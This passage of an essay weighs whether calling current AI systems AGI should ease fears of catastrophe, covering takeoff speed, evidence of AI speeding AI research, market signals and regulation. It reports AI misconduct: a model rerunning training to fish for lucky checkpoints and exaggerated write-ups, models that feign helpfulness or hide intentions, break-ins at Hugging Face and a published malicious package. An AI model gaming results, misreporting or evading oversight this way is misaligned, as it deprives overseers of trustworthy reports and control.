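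Cowen, an economist who co-writes the blog Marginal Revolution, comes closer to holding both halves of the argument. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, he wrote, "I think it is AGI, seriously" (Marginal Revolution's *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?*). He also wrote that AGI is "not much of a social event per se", because people will take a long time to learn to use it properly. That August he reprinted Sacks's post in full under the heading *David Sacks is correct*. He wrote that he was pleased with GPT-5 but that it did not suggest the more extreme scenarios, destructive or utopian, were right, "quite the contrary".

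Across two posts, Cowen wrote that AGI is here, that no intelligence explosion has followed and that the extreme scenarios look less likely. He did not combine these claims into one argument, and that argument would be weak. His test for AGI was to ask o3 a lot of questions and then consider how much smarter he had expected AGI to be. A model could pass that test and still be of little use in a research laboratory, but an explosion requires a system that can do AI research. Few people who believed in an intelligence explosion would have expected o3 to start one.

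### Several leaders instead of one

Sacks's main observation has held up well. In October 2026, fourteen months after his post, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.1, were tied not far behind. These rankings cover released models, and a company may have a bigger lead with models it hasn't released, but no company has publicly pulled far ahead of the others.

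No project has pulled far ahead, so anyone who expected that to happen long before AI could do its own research was mistaken. This is much weaker evidence about what will happen once AI can do that research. A believer in fast takeoff could expect the leaders to stay close until one of them has a system that can do most of the research, and then expect that one to pull ahead.

A small lead could matter a lot at that point. Suppose one company is three months ahead of its nearest rival. If AI's ability doubles every year, the leader's system is about 1.2 times as capable as the rival's. If the doubling time falls to a month, the same three-month lead makes it eight times as capable. The rival might still catch up by hiring the leader's staff or studying its products, but it would have to act quickly.

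Specialization is even less reassuring, because coding and mathematics, two of Sacks's examples, are skills that AI research requires. A model with those skills could speed up the development of better models even if it were bad at other tasks, such as writing novels.

Sacks also quotes the investor Balaji Srinivasan, who expects many models with similar capabilities to produce a balance of power between "various human/AI fusions" instead of one dominant AGI. This is a better reason for optimism. If one company's AI got out of control, other companies could use comparable systems against it, provided some of those systems reliably acted in people's interests. But if every company trained its models in much the same way, they might all have the same flaw, and having more models would not help. Close competition also gives each company a reason to spend less time on safety, since a rival could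 overtake it in a few months.

### How things could go wrong slowly

Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI and now heads the Alignment Research Center, is the best-known defender of the idea that takeoff could be slow and still end badly. In a 2018 essay he defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. He expected AI to have large effects before superintelligence arrived, because a somewhat weaker system would come first and already be very useful.

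Even Christiano's slow takeoff would be fast by ordinary standards. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, while the world economy grows at around 3% and takes more than 20 years to double. Nothing like that has happened yet, so the lack of dramatic change so far is little evidence for a slow takeoff over a fast one that has not begun.

In 2019 Christiano described two ways people could lose control without a sudden leap. In the first, companies and governments use AI to pursue whatever they can measure. They can measure a fall in reported crime more easily than crime prevented, and a rise in reported satisfaction more easily than an improvement in people's lives. As AI gets better at pursuing such targets, those targets increasingly shape the world, and people gradually lose the ability to steer it toward what they wanted.

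In the second scenario, training favors systems that seek influence, because doing so is often a good way to score well. These systems behave helpfully while that serves them, and they spread through the economy. Then a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster makes many of them fail at once, and people can no longer manage without the systems or take back control.

Either scenario could develop gradually without a single leading model, even while five companies with similar products compete vigorously, the situation Sacks called "Goldilocks".

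Good's forecast depends most directly on the loop in which machines design better machines. Bostrom's 2014 book emphasizes the possibility of one project gaining a decisive lead, so closely matched competitors are some evidence against the future he described. Omohundro's and Carlsmith's arguments depend on neither a fast takeoff nor a single leader. Yudkowsky expects sudden gains, but his claim that people get only one try at aligning a dangerously capable AI could be true even if such an AI were another decade away.

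A slow takeoff would still be safer than a fast one, other things being equal, because people would see more warning shots and have longer to respond. Someone convinced that takeoff will be slow should worry less, but to justify that view they need evidence about what happens when AI does a large share of AI research.

### AI research by AI in late 2026

There was little such evidence when Sacks posted, and there is now much more. Part of research is choosing experiments well, which matters to the loop because experiments use scarce chips. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model under test only designed experiments and drew conclusions, while a separate AI, the same one every time, wrote the code and ran the experiments. Each attempt had up to 40 hours of computing on one advanced chip. The researchers also recruited 24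 human experts, assigned at least two to each problem under the same conditions, and used the best human attempt as the standard.

Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts'. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

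Other results in the same paper are less dramatic. If computing time is ignored, the quality of the models' final results doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no sign of acceleration. On four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn also hid the scoring method from two models, because real research rarely comes with a clear score. The models' efficiency fell by half or more, although four problems are too few to be sure of the drop.

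They also checked whether the models invented anything. None of the models' 540 final submissions contained a component that was new to the research literature, but none of the human experts' submissions did either. Most of the experts' entries combined published methods, as did many of the models'. The tasks may not have called for invention, or 40 hours of computing may be too little for it.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a test in which Epoch asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to find a training method as good as one from a recent human paper that neither model had seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. It repeated nearly identical training runs, in its own words "purely to fish for better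 checkpoints", so that a lucky result would look like progress. Both models' write-ups exaggerated how new and useful their methods were.

Newer models that had probably seen the human paper during training also failed to match it fully. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, though they call its progress exceptionally fast. The misleading reports are a safety problem, and they also slow the loop because people have to spend time checking the work.

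These two tests are compatible. Models have become very good at improving a score when given a clear problem, but remain poor at devising a new method and carrying it through. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay based on two case studies, likewise warns that the usual benchmarks cover narrow tasks where success is easy to check. Nobody knows how much invention the loop needs. If most progress comes from tuning and combining known methods, today's skills could advance it considerably.

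The most direct evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which researchers at METR, a testing group, used deep access to Anthropic to estimate how much AI was speeding up its work. Their central estimate, as summarized in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed most of the acceleration to AI and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

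Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A doubled pace could also be either the beginning of the loop or a one-time gain from good coding tools, after which progress stays fast but stops accelerating. Naam had made the skeptical case that September in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, and his question was still reasonable.

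Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is AI roughly doubling the fastest earlier pace. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company has already crossed it. She works at METR but did not work on the assessment. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

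Several forecasters changed their minds after METR's report. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now think an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model gave the speedup they now infer less than a 4% chance. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

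Their record this year is a reason for caution about both sets of numbers. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their "AI 2027" scenario. By November the team thought the AI-driven speedup was five months ahead of the same scenario. Events may have moved that fast, but a forecast that changes this much after one heavily redacted report could change again after the next. Mowshowitz, who is no optimist, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under half.

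Christiano, who did the most to defend slow takeoff, has also become more alarmed and does not take the quiet start as a sign that disaster won't follow. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that in November Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, adds that Christiano sees a 50% chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can.

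The researcher Ege Erdil is much more doubtful. In a debate with Kokotajlo that month, he gave around a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. The two agreed that the gap between their estimates was not huge and that either one justified a serious plan (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).

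AI has only recently begun to do much of the research on AI, so the feedback loop that could cause a sudden takeoff has not yet been properly tested. Sacks's argument would be strong if the loop had been tested and no takeoff had followed. The skeptic in that debate still gives an intelligence explosion a one-in-five chance within just over two years.

### What investors' choices reveal

Cowen thinks people's investments are a better guide to what they believe than their forecasts. In August 2026, he used Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* to challenge people who worry about AI to spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options far out of the money. A put gives its owner the right to sell an asset at a fixed price. If that price is far below today's, the put is cheap and usually expires worthless, but it pays a lot in a crash. Few worriers buy these puts, and Cowen suspects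 they don't really expect things to be so bad.

Cowen was answering the writer Tom Chivers, who expects AI to boost the economy enormously but sees some risk that it kills everyone. Betting against the market would lose money if AI boosts the economy and would be pointless if it kills everyone. Yglesias makes a similar point in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* (2026). People worried about AI safety have mostly given him bullish investment advice, such as buying Nvidia shares, because they expect AI to be extremely powerful. He writes that, in financial terms, the opposite of their view is that AI is a bubble. He admits it is "a little embarrassing" for them that their bets look so much like an optimist's.

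Cowen replies that most disasters would include a frightening period when markets had crashed but people were still alive to collect. This is a good reply to some of the fears, and arithmetic shows which. Suppose a put option costs $10,000 and pays $500,000 if the market crashes within the year. It breaks even if the chance of a crash is 2%. Now suppose a buyer thinks AI has a 2% chance of killing everyone that year, but that only one in four such disasters would include a crash early enough for the money to be useful. AI then adds half a percentage point to the chance of a useful payout, so the put is worth buying only if other causes add the remaining 1.5 points.

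The middle period would be long in Christiano's slow scenarios, so people who expect those have the most reason to take Cowen's advice. That period might hardly exist in a fast takeoff, where an AI hides its intentions until it can win. The market test is therefore weakest for a fast takeoff, the scenario Sacks set out to refute.

Rohit Krishnan at first thought that people worried about AI should be able to bet on their beliefs, but he changed his mind. On his blog, Strange Loop Canon, he argues that a bet needs a specific market and a clear way to settle it, so people who can't say what will happen or when have little to bet on. This gives them a reason not to buy puts, but it also supports the complaint that their forecasts are hard to test.

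### Interest rates and extinction

Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, prefers to use real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. He thinks share prices are a poor test, Roytburg reports. Competition could keep AI companies' profits low, and fear of AI could push shares down. Rapid growth would also raise interest rates, which would make future profits worth less today, so AGI could in theory make Nvidia's shares fall.

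The link between growth and interest rates comes from people's willingness to save. Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has less reason to put money aside now, so borrowers have to offer more. In a standard model,

r = ρ + γg + δ

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth they expect, γ is how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer, and δ is the yearly chance that they will not be alive to enjoy their savings. Halperin's rule of thumb, that each extra percentage point of growth adds about a point to real rates, corresponds to γ = 1. If investors expected the growth of 5%, 10% or more that some AI leaders talk about, he argues, real rates would be somewhere near 10%.

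Real interest rates have risen three to four percentage points since 2021, but they are nowhere near the level they would reach if investors expected a singularity. Halperin attributes part of the rise to spending on data centers and sees no sign of such an expectation. This is consistent with Cowen's view that AGI is not much of a social event, but it is equally consistent with Halperin's view that AGI has "absolutely" not been achieved.

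The economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that when companies released major models, long-term Treasury yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average and stayed lower for weeks. Halperin says this would suggest that the market was disappointed. In terms of the formula, investors may have lowered their forecast of growth. But they may also have lowered their estimate of δ because the new model seemed less dangerous than they had feared. Or the release may have made them nervous, and they pushed yields down by buying government bonds for safety. The last two explanations have opposite implications for the fears, and the average fall in yields isn't enough to determine which is right.

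A risk of extinction can in principle raise real interest rates through δ, but the effect may be too small to see. Carlsmith's 2022 estimate was a little over 10% by 2070, or about 0.2% a year. If every investor in the world accepted it, real rates would rise by about 0.2 points, and nobody could pick that out from a rise of three or four points with other causes. Belief in a 50% chance of extinction within ten years would add about seven points, so today's rates are fairly good evidence that investors as a group do not believe the risk is that high.

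Investors can be wrong. US share prices reached a record high on 19 February 2020, almost four weeks after China had locked down Wuhan, and then fell by a third as the pandemic spread. Investors corrected that mistake quickly, partly because anyone who saw it early could make a fortune. An investor who foresees an economic boom before everyone else can also profit, by betting on rising interest rates. But an investor who correctly foresees extinction can only spend their savings sooner, and will never have the profits to move the market.

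## How calling current systems AGI changes the sense of urgency

When most people hear that AGI has arrived, they either relax or hurry, without working out what a risk of extinction should do to interest rates. Those who relax may think that the feared event has happened and life went on, while those who hurry may think that the time for preparing has run out. Neither group has learned anything new about the models, because calling a model AGI doesn't change what it can do.

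Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a declaration of AGI calls for no action. They are right to the extent that people who have used the term to make plans still have to look at what the systems can do. Suppose an official expected AGI in 2040 and superintelligence ten years later. If she accepts that AGI arrived in 2026, she could move her date for superintelligence from 2050 to 2036, which would be a strong reason to hurry. She could also decide that the 2026 systems fall short of what she meant by AGI and keep her dates. Once she has looked at what the systems can do, she can choose between these responses without relying on the term.

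### Declaring AGI to end the waiting

In *AGI is here (and I feel fine)*, the novelist and programmer Robin Sloan (2026) declares that AGI has been achieved, partly as a tactic but also because he believes it. He argues that "general" is the important word in the phrase, and that language models turned out to do a vast range of things, while earlier landmark systems such as AlphaGo did only one. He dates the arrival to 2020, when OpenAI's researchers showed that GPT-3 could do many language tasks better than models trained specifically for them. He thinks those researchers would have called the models of 2026 AGI at once if they had seen them. He suspects that people in the industry now hesitate to use the term because "it feels like more should have changed."

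Sloan's tactic of calling current systems AGI is aimed at the industry's promises. As long as AGI stays slightly out of reach, companies can keep promising that utopia is near and asking for a bit more money and electricity. Sloan wants to congratulate them on their success and ask, "What now?" He hopes this will end "any-minute-now millenarianism" and leave an ordinary product that people can judge. He points out that the computer enthusiasts of the 1970s and 1980s got much of what they had foreseen, including a computer for everyone and a global network, but the result was not utopia.

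Sloan criticizes the expectation of an imminent transformation. He does not discuss catastrophe, alignment or safety, and when he says he feels fine, he is not claiming to have survived a danger. But a reader could easily extend his point to suggest that if the promises attached to AGI were empty, perhaps the threats were too.

That extension doesn't work, because Sloan's definition is so easy to meet that it covers GPT-3, a model Carlsmith was not sure could plan at all. Sloan also says that current models lack the "implacable eventual generality of a diligent human", who can keep working on an unfamiliar puzzle until they solve it. The classic risk arguments are largely about machines that do have this persistence, so someone can agree with Sloan that AGI is here and dull and still fear those machines.

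### Declaring AGI to raise the alarm

*AGI is Here*, a post published on LessWrong in February 2026, makes the same declaration for the opposite purpose. Its author, whom readers address as Gordon, had been using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 for a little over two weeks. He writes that in 2018 he would have expected AGI to be able to think, plan, achieve goals and attempt most tasks a human can. He finds it hard to deny that the models can do the first three. The last is debatable because they cannot make a peanut butter sandwich, but he blames this mostly on the equipment around them.

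Gordon calls the result "minimum viable AGI", after the start-up term for the simplest version of a product worth releasing. He means a system just general enough to count as AGI, without the robot body or continual learning that people often include in the definition. He concludes that if AGI isn't here yet, it is coming soon, and that "we are nowhere near ready for it." In the comments he says he hopes the declaration will wake people up, and that he would like AI companies to coordinate on a pause.

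In his follow-up post, *What to Do About AGI*, he grants that current systems are not reliable enough to be a serious threat, but thinks they probably will be after "a few more weeks" and another round of improvements. He accepts that AGI has arrived and has not yet done anything terrible, but he is more worried than before. His position shows that someone can consistently accept steps 2 and 3 of the argument and reject its conclusion.

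Gordon's forecast is hard to grade because he did not define a serious threat. About five months later, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and other services, which may be the sort of thing he had in mind, though it took longer than the few weeks he predicted. Readers may reasonably remember only that his deadline passed.

*What to Do About AGI* recommends talking to friends and family, pressing governments for policies that buy time, and doing more safety research. Gordon adds that people needn't call the systems AGI if they don't want to. This concession is sensible, but it makes the earlier post's title seem less necessary.

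Several readers of *AGI is Here* thought the title could do harm. One feared that people would look at current models, feel underwhelmed and take less notice of the next warning. This reader preferred to tell people what AI could do three years ago, last year and last month, because that record is alarming however people define AGI. Another reader said that constant alarm had driven them and a friend away from the site, though the friend still believed in the danger and was trying to work on it. Two people are a small sample, but a warning that mostly reaches people who are already convinced could plausibly exhaust them without recruiting anyone else.

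A third reader borrowed a comparison from the philosopher Toby Ord. Hikers climbing into mist may never agree on when they entered the cloud, but at some point they need to rope together so that nobody gets lost. The comparison fits both Sloan and Gordon fairly well. They disagree about how to feel about reaching AGI, but the practical question is how well anyone can foresee what comes next.

### Why nobody may ever hear an agreed alarm

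Gordon hoped that a declaration of AGI would work as an alarm. Yudkowsky had argued in 2017, in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, that people should not expect one. He began with an experiment published in 1968 by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley. They asked groups of three students to fill out a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. In five of the eight groups nobody reported it, even when the students were coughing. Students reacted 75% of the time when they were alone, but only 10% of the time when they sat with two actors who pretended not to care.

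Yudkowsky argues that each student tried to look calm while checking the others, and so saw only calm people. A fire alarm solves this problem because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. It works even though smoke coming from under a door is better evidence of a fire. Yudkowsky could not recall ever leaving a building because of an alarm and finding that there was a fire.

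He expected many signs of approaching AGI but no "fire alarm" that would get people to agree it was close. People can always explain a milestone away, sometimes correctly. He notes that when a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, researchers learned mainly that chess was easier to play with narrow methods than some had thought. Experts may not know what is coming either. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, an explainer on the same idea, lists chess, Go, the Turing test, making art and driving cars as feats that many people once proposed as signs that AGI was near. AI has since managed them all, and none produced general agreement that AGI was close.

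Yudkowsky predicted in his essay that there would be "no fire alarm that is not an actual running AGI", so he allowed that a running AGI might itself serve as the alarm. If Huang and Sloan are right, AGI is now running, yet people are still arguing about whether it is AGI. Yudkowsky presumably had a more capable system in mind, but he still seems to have been too hopeful, because a system can meet several published definitions of AGI without anyone feeling an urgent need to act.

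On the other hand, Yudkowsky seems to have overestimated how badly people need an agreed signal. In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They did so without first agreeing that AGI was near, and OpenAI has twice paused training over particular safety problems without any such agreement. Yudkowsky would certainly reply that these steps are far too small. If they are, the main obstacle now is disagreement about the danger and the downsides of precautions, rather than fear of looking silly.

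In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky writes that in MIRI's early days, people who planned to donate "next year" were often still planning to donate next year when the year came round. He expected the same from researchers who said they would work on alignment once AGI was closer. A declaration that AGI has arrived is a fair occasion to ask those researchers what they are doing about alignment. Anyone who promised to start when AGI arrived, and who now says it has, should either start or explain what changed.

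### Experiments on names and warnings

An experiment could test whether the word "AGI" calms people or alarms them. The nearest evidence comes from *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2021), which varied only the name of a decision-making system. In the first study, 397 people, most of them in the UK, each rated one of ten terms, such as "artificial intelligence", "computer program" or "sophisticated statistical model". They were not told how the system worked.

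The names clearly affected what people imagined. On a five-point scale, participants rated the capabilities of "artificial intelligence" at 4.01 on average and those of a "sophisticated statistical model" at 3.44. They were also more inclined to attribute human qualities such as intentions to artificial intelligence (2.39) than to a "computer" (1.65), and they thought humans had less control over it (3.52 against 4.22). A grander name might therefore make a system seem both more useful and harder to control.

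But the name made no significant difference when participants judged whether the system could do 13 specific tasks better than a human, from predicting the weather to diagnosing mental illness. Langer and colleagues suggest that the direct comparison with a human may have led people to ignore the name and just think of something that was not a person. If so, names may matter least when people have a specific task in mind.

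The second study gave 622 people short stories in which a system either assigned maintenance work in a factory or evaluated an employee from recordings of phone calls. Trust in the system that evaluated the employee averaged 2.48 out of 7 when it was called artificial intelligence and 3.67 when it was called a sophisticated statistical model. For assigning maintenance work, trust was higher when the system was called artificial intelligence, at 4.94 compared with 4.60 for the statistical model.

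"AGI" was not among the ten terms, so it would be rash to guess its effect from these results. The participants also knew almost nothing about the systems except their names, whereas more than a billion people now use AI and have their own impressions of it. A new name for a familiar chatbot may change their views very little, though it could have more effect on a legislator who has never watched an agent work.

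Wording can also affect experts' forecasts. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky cites a survey of 352 AI researchers by Grace and colleagues. Asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, the researchers gave even odds of it happening within 121 years. A random subset, asked instead about every task, gave even odds within 44 years. A machine that could do every task could presumably do every occupation, so the two answers are hard to reconcile. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that the researchers were giving numbers without really forecasting. Since descriptions of nearly the same machine can produce answers 77 years apart, anyone who reports how close people think "AGI" is should also report the exact question.

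Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested messages about extinction more directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines.

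The doom headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the rise was 0.31, which was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested. These effects are modest, given that participants read five such headlines in a row. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people rated as more likely than existential ones regardless of what they had read. In the second experiment, people who read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the result narrowly missed significance after the same correction, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it.

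This is fairly good evidence against the complaint that talk of extinction makes people forget about bias or job losses. It is weaker evidence about urgency, because someone can give a disaster a higher rating on a form and then do nothing about it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigns centered on extinction have not produced lasting public mobilization, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to grasp. They also tested messages on 1,063 people and recommend emphasizing harms closer to everyday life, such as lost jobs and damage to relationships and mental health.

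That may be good advice for building a movement, but if people mainly fear a loss of control, a campaign about jobs could create urgency about a different problem. It could win support for rules that help workers but do nothing to contain a misaligned system.

None of these experiments tests the effect of the label "AGI". A cheap way to test it would be to describe the same model to two groups, tell only one group that experts consider it AGI, and ask both how dangerous the next model will be and whether governments should slow its development. A survey of who believes that AGI exists could not replace this experiment, because people who already believe it probably differ from everyone else in other ways, such as how much they use AI.

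### Near misses and false alarms

Research on other hazards is relevant if the label changes how people interpret what AI has done so far. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and people working for NASA to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a failure, or a near miss in which luck prevented a failure. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both quite differently from the manager whose mission failed.

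In further experiments, people who learned about earlier near misses chose riskier options than people who did not. In one experiment, Dillon and Tinsley showed both groups the same failure data but gave one group an added paragraph about near misses. They found that near misses made the situation feel less dangerous without necessarily lowering the probability of failure that people stated. Bayes' rule allows a small reduction in estimated risk after a quiet period, but someone could make that reduction correctly and still feel far safer than the new estimate justifies.

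*The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015) quotes a later paper by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, which found that people underestimate later danger when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, but take more precautions when they see it as a disaster that almost occurred. The malicious Python package that Claude Mythos 5 published in 2026 could be described either way. One description is that fifteen systems installed it without disaster. The other is that a model put malicious software in a library that programmers all over the world rely on. Someone who believes that AGI has arrived and proved harmless is more likely to choose the first description.

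The same tendency appears after earthquakes. *Freezing-Rain Experience and Household Preparedness* describes a study of the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake in northern California. Residents who had suffered little damage tended to conclude that the aftershocks would do them little harm either. They knew about the hazard, but their own experience of it had been mild.

AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, written for workplace safety professionals, overstates the evidence when it calls the research "unequivocal" that people find near misses more reassuring than alarming. *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter?*, a study of Irish agriculture students, reviews work on farm accidents and finds that some farmers became more cautious after a close call while others took more risks, and that the caution may fade with time. A farmer who has nearly lost an arm has felt the danger directly,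 unlike a reader of Anthropic's incident reports, so the public's reaction to AI incidents may be closer to that of the Californians with undamaged houses.

This research applies better to the break-ins of 2026 than to the quiet years before them. If the chatbots of 2023 were too weak to cause a catastrophe, luck did not prevent one, and people who felt reassured were not making the mistake this research describes. They would be making it if they felt equally reassured about much stronger agents.

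Gordon's critics worried about the opposite, that a false alarm about AGI would make people ignore a true one. There is less evidence for this than the fable of the boy who cried wolf suggests. In 1996 Hurricane Bertha threatened South Carolina but struck North Carolina, and Hurricane Fran arrived later the same season. Dillon reports in *Close encounters* that Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied the evacuations and found no sign that the false alarm over Bertha had made people less willing to leave for Fran.

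Coastal residents know from experience that hurricanes change course, can follow a storm on television, and trust forecasters to report when it has turned away. The audience for AI warnings lacks these advantages. People who warn about AI would do well to copy the forecasters by promptly saying when a particular model turns out to be less dangerous than expected. A failed warning can be fair evidence against the person who gave it, but reporting it promptly gives people a reason to listen next time.

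### What laws and contracts respond to

The public's mood matters less if rules take effect regardless of it. Lawmakers have mostly avoided the term "AGI" and written rules that depend on how much computing power was used to train a model, or on what the model can do.

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 calculations, and the European Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, including its capabilities. The Act defines a general-purpose model partly as one "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". That is close to a definition of AGI by Sloan's undemanding standard, and legislators adopted it in 2024 under a different name. In California, SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

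Federal proposals refer more to how advanced or dangerous a model is than to AGI. The executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, as Lawfare described in October. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three proposals in Congress, none of them yet law, that would let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

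Private agreements have relied on the term "AGI" more often. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before it did. In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research methods were to last until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.

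| Rule, proposal or agreement | What brings it into effect | Depends mainly on |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | More than 10^25 training calculations, or designation by the Commission | Computing power, with capability as an alternative |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 training calculations, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Computing power and company size |
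| MONITOR Act (proposed) | Plans to release an advanced model | How advanced the model is |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Dangerous models and fast growth in capabilities | Capability |
| OpenAI's charter (2018) | A safety-conscious rival close to building AGI | The name |
| OpenAI and Microsoft's agreement (October 2025) | A panel's confirmation that OpenAI has achieved AGI | The name |

A threshold of computing power is practical because nobody has to define intelligence, and a developer can estimate the number of calculations before training begins. But that number is a crude guide to danger. As training methods improve, a model below the threshold can become as capable as an older one above it, and the open-weight models above 10^25 calculations have so far caused no catastrophe. Capability is closer to what people care about, though regulators have to measure it with tests that some models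 can recognize as tests.

The name is the worst of the three. Anyone can apply it, and the companies best placed to do so have a financial interest in the answer. Applying it can also cancel a precaution by accident. OpenAI's promise to help a rival covers the period before AGI exists, so if AGI has arrived, the promise no longer applies. A company could escape such commitments by announcing that it had built AGI. There is no evidence that OpenAI had this in mind when Brockman announced the AGI era, but people who draft safety commitments should avoid giving anyone the option.

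OpenAI's precautions in 2026 did not depend on the AGI label, since the company took them in response to what particular models could do or had done. Its September pause and the White House's agreement with AI companies on voluntary commitments both came within weeks of the announcement of the AGI era. The timing is not enough to establish whether the label made any difference, because both also came after the July break-ins, and the federal framework for early access dates from June, before Brockman and Huang made their September declarations.

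### From AGI to superintelligence

As more people have declared AGI achieved, the best-known warnings have shifted to the word "superintelligence". In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that AGI would kill people, but his 2025 book with Soares is about superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter asked for a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4. Its open letter of October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely.

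Switching to the term "superintelligence" is partly a return to older usage, since Bostrom used it as the title of his 2014 book and Good's "ultraintelligent machine" meant much the same thing. The switch also makes the warnings clearer, because nobody can refute a claim about superintelligence by pointing to a chatbot. But people who remember the earlier wording may think the danger has been postponed again, so writers who change terms should say so and explain why.

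The meaning of "superintelligence" may not stay clear for long. Companies that no longer want to promise AGI can promise superintelligence instead, and Meta named its laboratory Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025. Huang already says that superintelligence has arrived in some fields, such as driving. On 29 September 2026, an executive order directed US federal agencies to use the term "Super Intelligence" for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained that November in *What's In A Name?* The order did not change the legal definition of AI, so the new name alone does not make any rule apply to more systems.

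The order gives the same name to the machine Bostrom feared and to a program that sorts an agency's mail. Nobody has shown that the renaming made officials or the public more or less worried. Langer and colleagues' results suggest that a grander name could make software sound both more capable and harder to control, but they also show that the effect can reverse from one task to the next.

Somebody will probably now repeat the original argument with the new term, saying that the government has had Super Intelligence since September 2026 and everyone is fine. The reply would again be that the warning was about a different kind of system. It will be more convincing from people who have already said what such a system could do, because calling a mail sorter Super Intelligence in an executive order does not give it those abilities.
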